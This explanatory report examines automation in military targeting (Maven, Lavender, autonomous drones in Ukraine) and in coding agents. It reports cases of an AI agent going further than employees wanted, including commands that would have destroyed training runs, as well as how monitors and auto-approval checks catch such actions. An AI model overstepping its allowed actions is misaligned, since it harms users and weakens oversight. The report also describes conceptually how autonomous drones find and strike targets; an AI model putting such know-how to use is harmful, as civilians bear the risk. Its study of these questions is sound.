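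These changes address the reported failure. A program that compares every site with recent images and public listings could well have caught the school, and fatigue would not make it less accurate after the first 500 sites. Maven still cannot correct the military's official databases, however, so a person must fix any wrong entry it finds. Officials blamed the strike on a habit among some staff of assuming that Maven would flag bad intelligence, which it did not do at the time. The new warnings may encourage that habit, because now that Maven sometimes flags errors, staff have more reason to treat the absence of a warning as proof that a site is military.

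The public listings are probably the most useful addition because they do not depend on the military's records. A check that uses the same database as the original recommendation would repeat the database's mistakes, just as two Patriot radars could share the same fault.

### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender in +972 Magazine, relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. Unlike Maven in Minab, which listed a place, Lavender reportedly labelled people, giving almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It based the scores on surveillance data such as people's contacts and how often they changed phones. In the first weeks of the war it marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

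The officers said the army approved general use of these lists about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% correct. If the error rate was the same across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The officers said those wrongly listed included police and civil defence workers, and people who shared a name with a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one.

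One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing. He mainly checked that the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women. This check would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a male civil defence worker. An officer would therefore have missed most of the errors even when he carried out the review exactly as instructed.

The officers also said that in the early weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilians to be killed for each junior militant, and that it often bombed suspects at home at night. If so, wrongly labelling one person a militant could lead to the death of a whole family. Commanders made both choices, and a more accurate program would not have changed them.

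The army rejected the account, saying it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently under international law and the army's own rules.

The two sides agree that a person approved each strike. They disagree about how much that person examined, and neither has published records that would settle the question. The six officers' accounts are detailed, but readers cannot check the officers' identities or how typical their experience was. The army has not said how long its analysts' examinations took. It denies using AI to identify militants, but this is hard to reconcile with a 2023 talk by the head of an Israeli intelligence unit's AI centre. The Guardian reported that he had described a machine-learning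 tool that helped find unknown members of Hamas in 2021, though he too insisted that people made the final decisions.

### Approval under time pressure

A reviewer can read a name and glance at a few facts in 20 seconds. At that rate, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At half an hour per name, the work would take 18,500 hours.

The American figures are less extreme but also suggest that software shortens human review. Joey Temple, a targeting officer in the US Army, told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. At those rates, his average time per target would fall from two minutes to 45 seconds. He was describing his own work, not the Iran campaign, and nobody has reported how long reviewers spent on the school.

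A Patriot crew that waits too long may die, but the school in Minab had stood in the same place for years, and nothing about it required a decision that morning. The pressure came from the plan to strike so many places on the first day. Surprise is a real military reason for such a plan, because an enemy who has been hit once will move equipment and hide its leaders, but fixed buildings can be checked before the war starts.

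These checks would not have taken many people. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets takes 500 hours. Central Command's former team of ten could have done it in 50 hours each, a little over a week, but the one specialist who remained would have needed more than 12 weeks. According to Albergotti, thousands of people collect and analyse intelligence for these lists, so the US military could have done the checks if it had assigned enough of them to the task.

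The public commitment to keep a human in the loop does not guarantee any of this. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) argues, as Hawley does about the Patriot crews, that a person at the controls can give a false sense of security. Kahn adds that human control can make things worse. US Navy pilots keep their hands off the stick during F/A-18 catapult launches from carriers, because the computer sets the correct angle more reliably than they can. Kahn wants armed forces to rely on testing, training and rules that take automation bias into account.

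Her catapult example also shows why targeting is harder. A carrier crew sees within seconds whether a launch has worked, and engineers can count the failures over thousands of launches. An analyst who approves a strike on the wrong building may never find out. Without that feedback, the analyst cannot learn when to distrust the software, and the military cannot easily tell how often its reviewers are wrong.

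### Airwars' study of Somalia

Official records of civilian deaths in Somalia show how weak the feedback can be. In 2019 the US command for Africa said that more than 100 strikes there since 2017 had not killed any civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*. It has since confirmed some civilian deaths. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists five that US forces have confirmed since 2007, while Airwars itself estimates 91 to 167.

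In November 2026 Shabibi used Airwars' records to look for a change when Maven arrived in Somalia. He compared the two years before December 2017 with the two years after. The table's counts come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the study, and the deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
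| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the numbers are small, roughly 9 such strikes before and 31 after, and the rise could easily be due to chance.

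The study cannot show that Maven caused the increase. The Pentagon does not disclose which strikes used AI, so Shabibi could compare only the periods, not strikes with and without Maven. In March 2017, according to The Intercept (2020), President Trump stopped requiring near certainty that strikes in parts of Somalia would not hurt civilians. Lower-ranking officers could also now approve strikes. These changes would have led to more strikes and more deaths even without new software. The looser rules also applied during the last nine months of the "before" period, which complicates the comparison.

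Shabibi acknowledges these problems, but he concludes more firmly that no evidence supports the claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Palantir disagrees, and told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war." Its claim is plausible because software can compare old and new images of every site on a list, as it now reportedly does at Central Command. But Palantir gave no figures in its statement, and the Pentagon has not published the records needed to test the claim.

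Software could also make each strike safer for civilians and still lead to more deaths if it makes strikes easier to carry out. US forces would have had to cut civilian deaths per strike by 58% to keep the minimum civilian death toll in Somalia at 25 while increasing strikes from 64 to 153.

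## Drones that choose their own targets in the war in Ukraine

Officers who use Maven still approve each strike, even if they spend less than a minute on it. Some of the newest attack drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine need no such approval. They are **autonomous weapon systems**, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Land mines arguably fit this definition too, since they explode when someone steps on them, as a French researcher points out in Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026). Unlike a mine, however, a drone can fly several kilometres to search for a target.

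Drones that choose their own targets are still rare. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024, and its forces began buying 10,000 with AI that year, equal to about 0.5% of that number. Kateryna Bondar reports these figures in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. She found that the AI drones did not usually carry out a whole attack by themselves, from finding a target to hitting it. The Ukrainian and Russian armies have since tested drones that reportedly do.

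### From steering a drone to choosing its target

A typical small attack drone carries a camera and an explosive charge. A pilot some kilometres away watches the video and steers the drone into the target. Engineers have handed this job to software in several steps, shown here for an attack on a lorry.

| Step | What the person decides | What the software does | Who can stop the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
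| The pilot steers throughout | Which lorry to hit, and how to reach it | Keeps the drone stable | The pilot, while the radio link works |
| The software holds a chosen target | Which lorry to hit | Flies the last stretch | The pilot, if the link still works |
| The software finds a target within a category | To attack lorries in a certain area | Picks a lorry and flies into it | Anyone watching the video, if the link still works |
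| No radio link remains | The area and the category, before launch | Everything after launch | Nobody |

In terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen, and the software follows it and flies the drone into it. The software steers for the final 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, or 4 to 36 seconds at 100 km/h. Russia and Ukraine have worked on drones with machine vision since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

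A pilot who marks a lorry is in the loop, because the drone attacks only what the pilot has chosen. But if jamming then cuts the link, the pilot is out of the loop for the last few seconds and cannot call off the attack if a bus stops beside the lorry.

Letting the software find the lorry is a bigger change, although the attack may look the same from the ground. The operator no longer chooses to attack a particular lorry they have seen, only lorries in general. Someone watching the video over a working link is still on the loop and may notice that the target is an ambulance. Without a link, people can prevent such a mistake only before launch.

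### Why jamming favours autonomy

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a drone uses, so the pilot loses the picture or control of the drone. Pilots have the most trouble at the end of the flight, when the drone is far away, close to the ground and near the jammers that protect the target. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) explains that the drone and the target can also be moving quickly relative to each other, which makes steering hard even with a clear picture. Terminal guidance helps with both problems.

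Defenders can respond by jamming a wider area, so that the pilot loses contact before seeing a target. A drone that finds targets by itself can still attack. The radio link then contributes little to the attack, and the enemy can trace its signals to the pilot. Engineers can therefore remove the link, but this also removes the only way to stop the drone. Each step solves a practical problem that the enemy has created, and nobody has to decide at the outset to take people out of the decision to attack. This drift has taken about three years in Ukraine, compared with about 25 years for the similar drift Hawley described in the Patriot.

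Both armies also avoid jamming with fibre-optic drones, which keep the pilot in control. The drone unreels a very thin glass cable as it flies, and the cable carries the video and commands. A jammer cannot interrupt them, and the enemy has no radio signal to trace. The pilot sees the target clearly until the last moment and can still turn the drone away.

The cable limits the drone's range, adds weight and can snag or break. Each drone also needs a trained pilot for the whole flight, so the cable does not help an army that wants one soldier to launch dozens of drones. Still, fibre-optic drones show that jamming alone does not force an army to let software choose targets. A shortage of pilots and a wish to attack in large numbers are also reasons to do so.

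### Hit rates with and without guidance

The most widely quoted figures on how much the software helps are Bondar's, from March 2025. She puts the hit rate at about 10 to 20% for manually steered drones and about 70 to 80% for drones that navigate by themselves, including on the final approach. Breaking Defense (2025) also quotes her estimate that crews could often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This roughly agrees with the hit rates, since a crew needs an average of about eight drones per hit at a 12% hit rate and 1.3 at 75%. Bondar calls the increase in hit rate three- to fourfold, although her ranges allow for anything between 3.5 and 8 times.

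Her report draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. These sources know the subject well, but the manufacturers also want to sell drones. Crews may also save guided drones for the targets that suit those drones best, which would make the software look better than it is.

According to CSIS, Ukrainian forces expected these drones to hit within a "reasonable radius" rather than at a specific point on the target. That may be accurate enough against a gun in a field, but it would not be against a vehicle parked outside a block of flats.

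In most of these attacks, a person still chose the target. The figures are therefore good evidence for terminal guidance, but they don't measure how well software chooses targets.

### The test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar

In June 2026 New Scientist published an account from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, of a test in which drones reportedly chose their own targets. The test was an attack around mid-2024 near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, two towns in eastern Ukraine.

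Kokhanovskyy told dev.ua (2026) that ten small four-rotor drones flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which the software searched for targets by itself. The drones had no link to anyone and sent back no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Piloted drones later inspected the area, and their crews concluded that the ten drones had killed "a couple of soldiers" and hit one truck.

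If each of these took one drone, only three of the ten drones found anything to hit. But several drones may have attacked the same target, and nobody has said how many targets there were, so the result is weak evidence of how well the software worked.

The account rests on Kokhanovskyy's word. He is a drone maker and was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, so he had an interest in impressing his audience. But Ukraine's stated policy forbids what he described, so as a supplier to its army he also had some reason not to invent it. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, according to *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary in Small Wars Journal by Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum.

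An earlier summary, Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), calls the mission a one-off. One academic took the lack of further missions as a sign that drones fight better with people in the loop, but the army may equally have stopped for legal or political reasons. The mission may not have been the first such attack. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used a Turkish drone able to attack without a data link to an operator, though it did not establish that one had killed anyone by itself.

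If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, people chose the place and time at least ten minutes before the first attack, and the software treated whatever it found there as a target. In that time, a medic or a resident could have walked into the area without anyone knowing.

### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the southern front. One of them killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. In August The New York Times reported that Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators believed that drone had flown without an operator. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises their evidence. The drone was a Molniya, a small winged type, and flew in a group of about six.

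According to the investigators, someone programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station. It could use stored images of the terrain to stay on course. Near the station, the software was supposed to pick the exact target from the kinds of object it had been trained to recognise, which reportedly included propane tanks.

The drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded before it reached the tanks, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian news agency report, adds that it crashed into a wall and that the debris killed the three civilians. As far as anyone knows, then, the software steered badly rather than mistaking a person for a tank.

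The investigators examined this drone and others of the same type used in attacks on the city. The table shows how much can be concluded from each finding.

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator | Nobody could steer them or call them off | A drone that simply flies to a fixed point needs no antenna either |
| The group of about six sent no radio signals | The same | The same |
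| Each wreck that investigators opened held a small Nvidia computer | The drone could process images on board | It might have used the computer only to find its way |
| The computer held images of the terrain | The drone navigated by comparing them with what its camera saw | This is navigation, not a choice of target |
| The code showed which kinds of object to recognise and attack | The software could choose a target within a category | Whether it had chosen one before it hit the building |

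The code is the most important finding because it is the only one that directly concerns the choice of target. The experts could read it because the Russians had not encrypted the computer. Outsiders, however, have to rely on the experts' account of what it contains, and Ukraine has an interest in drawing attention to Russian weapons of this kind.

The hardware is better documented. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two of the drones that had failed to explode. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that their computers were Jetson Orins, a civilian module that costs a few hundred dollars. But Meduza notes that the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

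It is therefore very likely that no person could control the drones in flight, and likely that the drones could pick their own final targets. It is still an inference that the drone that killed three people had begun to pick its own target.

Bondar called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, makes a slightly broader claim, that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has caused without a human in the loop. Neither claim conflicts with Kokhanovskyy's about an earlier Ukrainian attack on soldiers.

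If the investigators are right, a person still chose to send explosives to a petrol station in a city. That decision probably endangered civilians more than the software's choice of which tank to hit. A pilot might have hit the same wall, or reached the tanks and killed more people. But a pilot with a working link could have seen people at the station and turned away.

### Ukraine's tests in Crimea and its stated limits

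Ukraine's armed forces have also been using Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014, to test systems that select their own targets, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister whom Meduza cites. As of August 2026, there were no reports of deaths from these attacks.

Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. According to Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* (2026), its military officials still said in October 2026 that people decide when to use lethal force, while developers warned that autonomous weapons were getting closer.

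It is unclear what Ukraine forbids. Mako reports that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of intercepting a target, which, taken literally, would rule out the terminal guidance its forces openly use. Tom's Hardware describes a narrower ban on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans. The Crimean tests might comply with that ban if the drones attack only equipment, although an attack on a lorry would usually endanger its driver. The government could also argue that testing a weapon is different from deploying it. Ukraine had no formal definition of an autonomous weapon system when Bondar wrote her report, which makes such a rule easy to interpret loosely.

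The limits may also loosen. At the event where Kokhanovskyy spoke, other officials indicated that the government was discussing more flexible rules with defence companies.

### Russian developers who used Claude

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had banned a group of Russian developers who used its Claude models to work on a swarm of attack drones (for a detailed summary, see The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation*, 2026). The work began in mid-May, and the developers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and test the software.

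The drones were meant to share information and keep working together if some were lost. A small language model on board would decide whether to attack, keep observing or return. Other software would guide a drone to its target and give the order to detonate, with no person involved. That software could choose targets from several categories, including "person".

The developers also used captured battlefield footage from Ukraine to train software to tell friend from enemy, and classified Russian systems as friendly. This may work for vehicles, since the two armies use partly different models. The software seems much less likely to reliably distinguish a soldier from a farmer on camera, or to detect in time that a soldier is trying to surrender.

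Anthropic concluded that the group was a small freelance team that did civilian and military work and was not directly tied to the Russian government. The team used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance jobs. The developers said they had money from the Russian defence ministry and a state defence research fund, but Anthropic could not verify this. The Insider mentions simulations but no flights, so it is unclear how close the team came to a working swarm.

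The case was one of six involving conventional weapons that Anthropic described at the time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Of the others, three were in China, one in Yemen and another in Russia. None of the weapons cases involved the company's most capable models, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

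### What an army gains

Ukraine's strongest argument for autonomy is its shortage of soldiers. Russia has many more, and the officials Bondar interviewed described getting their troops out of direct combat as an existential necessity. Drone pilots are also targets. The Russian developers' plans, for instance, included software to locate opposing pilots from their radio links. A soldier who launches a drone without a link and leaves is harder to find than one who has to transmit for the whole flight.

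Software also makes it easier to replace the pilots an army loses. According to CSIS, soldiers can learn to use a drone with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, whereas learning to fly one by hand used to take many hours of practice. But if the enemy finds a way to fool the software, a soldier with 30 minutes' training cannot take over, which is the drawback Bainbridge described. Ukrainian schools still teach manual flying alongside the automatic modes, so the army will have pilots who can take over as long as it keeps paying for those lessons.

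Supporters also claim that autonomous drones are more precise, which could help civilians as well as the army. If a crew needs two drones per target instead of nine, seven fewer explosive charges go astray, which could save lives in a village. But a crew can get most of this benefit from terminal guidance, with a pilot choosing each target. Letting software choose helps further only when the pilot cannot see the target or no pilot is available, and in those cases nobody checks for bystanders.

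### Bystanders and missing records

A pilot who watches a target for half a minute may notice a child or a stretcher, though some pilots do not look, and others may see civilians and attack anyway. A drone without a link to a pilot can avoid only what its makers trained it to avoid, and the known tests give little reason to expect that this includes civilians. The Bakhmut drones reportedly attacked whatever they saw, and the reports on Zaporizhzhia describe what the software was trained to attack but mention no check for people nearby.

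Such drones also leave less evidence. Mako notes that without a data link there may be no video or operator's log, which makes it harder to investigate an attack or establish who is legally responsible. After the Bakhmut test, the army needed piloted drones to find out what had happened. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators learned as much as they did because the computer was not encrypted. Ukrainian developers routinely encrypt theirs to stop the enemy from copying them, and Russian developers could do the same.

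### Cheap spread

The drones in Zaporizhzhia used a computer that anyone can buy, whereas nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories. Nvidia denies selling the computer in Russia, but says that resellers offer it widely and that the company cannot track each one. According to CSIS, Ukrainian engineers save time and money by adapting free, publicly available vision software, which other countries and armed groups can also download.

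Skilled programmers have been harder to obtain, and general-purpose AI may change that. Anthropic tested how well several models could write software to guide a simulated drone into a vehicle that someone had already marked. Software written by its Claude Opus 5 model hit a brightly coloured parked vehicle on 80% of launches. The rate fell to 47% when the vehicle moved at a steady road speed, and to 8% for a drab vehicle. None of the models wrote software that could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, surrounded by decoys or trying to escape.

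Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, is well behind, with a score of 15% on the parked vehicle. But while Anthropic could ban the Russian team, Kimi K3's developer cannot ban a user who runs the model on their own computer.

These were simulations, and an attacker would still need explosives, working hardware and test flights. The results also suggest that following a chosen vehicle is still hard for the software these models write, and picking the right one among several is harder. But a group that does not care whom it kills may use such software before it is reliable.

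### Escalation between machines

Mako worries mainly about speed. If one army fields swarms that attack without approval, its opponent will feel pressure to automate its defences, because people cannot respond quickly enough. Each side's software then reacts to the other's, and fighting could intensify before any commander understands why. He compares this to a "flash crash" in financial markets. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped push US share prices down by about 9% within minutes, before they mostly recovered.

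Suppose two hostile countries keep autonomous drones along a quiet border. One side's system mistakes a flock of birds for incoming drones and launches interceptors. The other side's software detects the interceptors, classifies them as an attack and launches its own drones at the bases they came from. Each program has followed its rules, but within minutes people are dead and each government believes the other started it. If officers had been making the decisions, one of them might have waited to see whether anything arrived.

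No such exchange is known to have happened. The war in Ukraine is also a poor test of the argument, because the two armies already attack each other every day and a few more drone strikes would change little. The danger is greater in a crisis between countries that are not yet at war, especially if they have nuclear weapons.

Armies could reduce the risk by letting software shoot down drones but requiring a person to approve any attack on a base or on people. Mako thinks commanders may still come to see removing people as a practical necessity before their governments have approved it. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for years without agreeing on binding rules. Stock exchanges pause trading automatically when prices fall too fast and can cancel some trades afterwards, but an army cannot recall a drone launched without a radio link.

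## Software agents: from approving each step to approving none

Trading firms let software act without approval years before armies tested drones that did the same. For about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, a program at the US broker Knight Capital bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The program's only job was to send orders to stock exchanges. Today's software agents can write programs, search the web and fill in forms, and many of their users have stopped approving each step.

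### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges too quickly for anyone to approve each one. At best, staff could monitor the router and intervene.

The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the failure to an update a few days earlier. A technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test the old function again. The new code reused the switch that had once turned the old function on.

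When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders without tracking what it had already traded. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Staff had several chances to notice the problem. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the router and an error. Nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read such messages. After the opening, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and it could not stop the orders.

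The technicians then tried to fix the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function on those too. Knight had given them no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Over the 45 minutes they spent looking for the cause, the firm lost an average of about $10 million a minute.

The technicians were in much the same position as Bainbridge's operators. An automatic limit would have helped more than a more alert employee. The SEC pointed out that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when another system traded on test data by mistake, but had fixed only that system.

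The trading losses pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and its parent company merged with another trading firm the following July. Knight also paid a $12 million penalty.

### How an agent works

Knight's router could do only one kind of task, which it repeated millions of times. An agent can choose among tools for searching files, running commands, opening web pages and so on. A general-purpose model produces text, and when that text contains a request to use a tool, an ordinary program carries out the request and gives the model the result. Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to fix a checkout page that charges tax twice.

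1. The model writes a plan: find the code that adds tax, correct it and test the page.
2. It requests a search of the shop's files for the word "tax".
3. The surrounding program runs the search and returns the results, which show that two files add tax.
4. The model requests a change to one file and then a test. The test fails, so it requests another change.
5. When the tests pass, the agent stops and reports what it did. It may also stop earlier to ask a question.

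The model, rather than the developer, chooses each action after processing the result of the last, so nobody can list the actions in advance. This makes an agent useful for unfamiliar problems but harder to check beforehand than a fixed program.

Reading a file does no damage, but a single command can delete a database. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, therefore asked at first for permission before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). A developer who answers these prompts is in the loop. But a job with 60 such actions brings 60 interruptions, so users can also permanently approve a whole category of commands or turn the prompts off. A developer who does either is on the loop while watching the screen and out of the loop after walking away.

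### What users allow

Anthropic has published most of the available measurements of how people use these settings. It can see how customers use its product, but it also sells that product and benefits when they use it more. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) with two later figures on permission prompts. A "turn" runs from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

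| Measure | Less experienced, or earlier | More experienced, or later |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions of experience) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% (experienced users) |
| Length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds | Under 25 minutes (September 2025) | Over 45 minutes (January 2026) |
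| Times Anthropic's own staff intervened per session | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |
| Permission prompts that users accept | 93% (earlier figure) | 97% (August 2026) |

The 93% comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and the 97% from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over those months, so the long unattended runs came from a small minority of turns. Some runs have since become much longer. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories, an engineer describes starting an agent at 10 pm that finished at 5 am with three proposed code changes. He could not supervise the agent during those seven hours, but he could still review the changes before adding them to the company's software.

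People supervise agents less on harder tasks. In February Anthropic had Claude classify almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex. These figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of all the actions, or about 8,000, looked like ones that couldn't be undone, such as emailing a customer.

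### Inattentive or selective?

Anthropic argued in February that experienced users still supervise their agents. It said that beginners rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company concluded that rules requiring a person to approve every action would slow people down without necessarily making anything safer.

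The rise in interruptions supports this only weakly. Someone who no longer answers prompts can object only by interrupting, so interruptions could rise even if total checking fell. Many interruptions also have little to do with errors. The most common reason, at 32%, was to correct Claude or give it missing technical information, while 17% of the time users interrupted because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. If those shares hold for experienced users, they step in with corrections or information in about 3% of turns.

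The comparison also involves different people. It covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more skilled or more trusting from the start.

Users who accept 97% of commands may still be reading them carefully. If 97% of the commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would accept the same share. To find out whether users are reading the prompts, someone has to insert commands they should refuse.

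In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Automation complacency developed within a single session, with testers catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

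The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose. A developer whose own customer database is at stake would probably read more carefully. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful, and real users answer such prompts for much longer. Even if developers in their own projects caught three times as many, they would still miss more than half.

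Users pay attention when the question is worth answering. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a job, but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections must be about taste rather than safety. Still, a plan is short, comes once and concerns something the developer knows about, while the fortieth request to run a routine command gives the developer little to think about.

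So experienced users seem to be both selective and inattentive. They supervise the aims and results of a job but largely stop checking the individual actions. This works well when a bad action shows up in the result, for example as a broken checkout page, but badly when the action does damage before the user sees the result.

### Handing over the approval too

Anthropic responded to these findings by automating approval. In "auto mode", another AI system checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The company released a preview in March 2026 and made the mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August. In late October it began extending the change to most of its other Claude apps.

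In the experiment, the automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers caught only 6 that the check missed, so using both would have raised the total to just 943.

Anthropic commissioned the study and used it to justify a change that also makes its product more convenient. It reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. Anthropic had earlier tested a previous version of the check on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. The company acknowledged that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. It still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

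But many users had already abandoned careful review. According to Anthropic, about 48% of active users of the command-line version in June 2026 had a standing rule that in practice approved almost any command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. For these users, an imperfect automatic check is a clear improvement.

It also blocked some serious mistakes inside the company, including one that a tired engineer might well have approved. In one long session, Claude issued commands that would have shut down about 2,000 groups of running programs and destroyed hours of AI training on hundreds of processors.

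However, developers using auto mode now mainly see what the check blocks, instead of being shown every command, whether or not they read it. The same company makes both the agent and the check, so both may miss the same problems.

### How much work people now hand over

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with signs of agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. These figures measure how much people use agents, but not how large a job people can delegate to them.

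METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives models tasks that skilled people have also done and records how long the people took. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes, or take much longer.

The time horizon of the best public models was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

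The trend is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error that large, the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be as low as about 12 hours or as high as about 62.

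If an agent has a 27-hour horizon, a manager who gives it ten jobs of about three days' work each should expect about five to fail, and somebody still has to find out which five. METR (2026) warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. The agent may need help half as often, but its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

Many jobs have no automatic test of success. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Agents are therefore weakest at the judgements that supervisors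 find hardest to check.

Anthropic itself has delegated an unusually large share of its coding. Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October. The amount of code contributed per engineer each day was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to the same filing. Lines of code are a crude measure of work, but someone is still supposed to be responsible for them. An engineer who once spent 45 minutes checking a day's code would now have about one minute for the same amount, unless they spent more time checking or left most of it to software.

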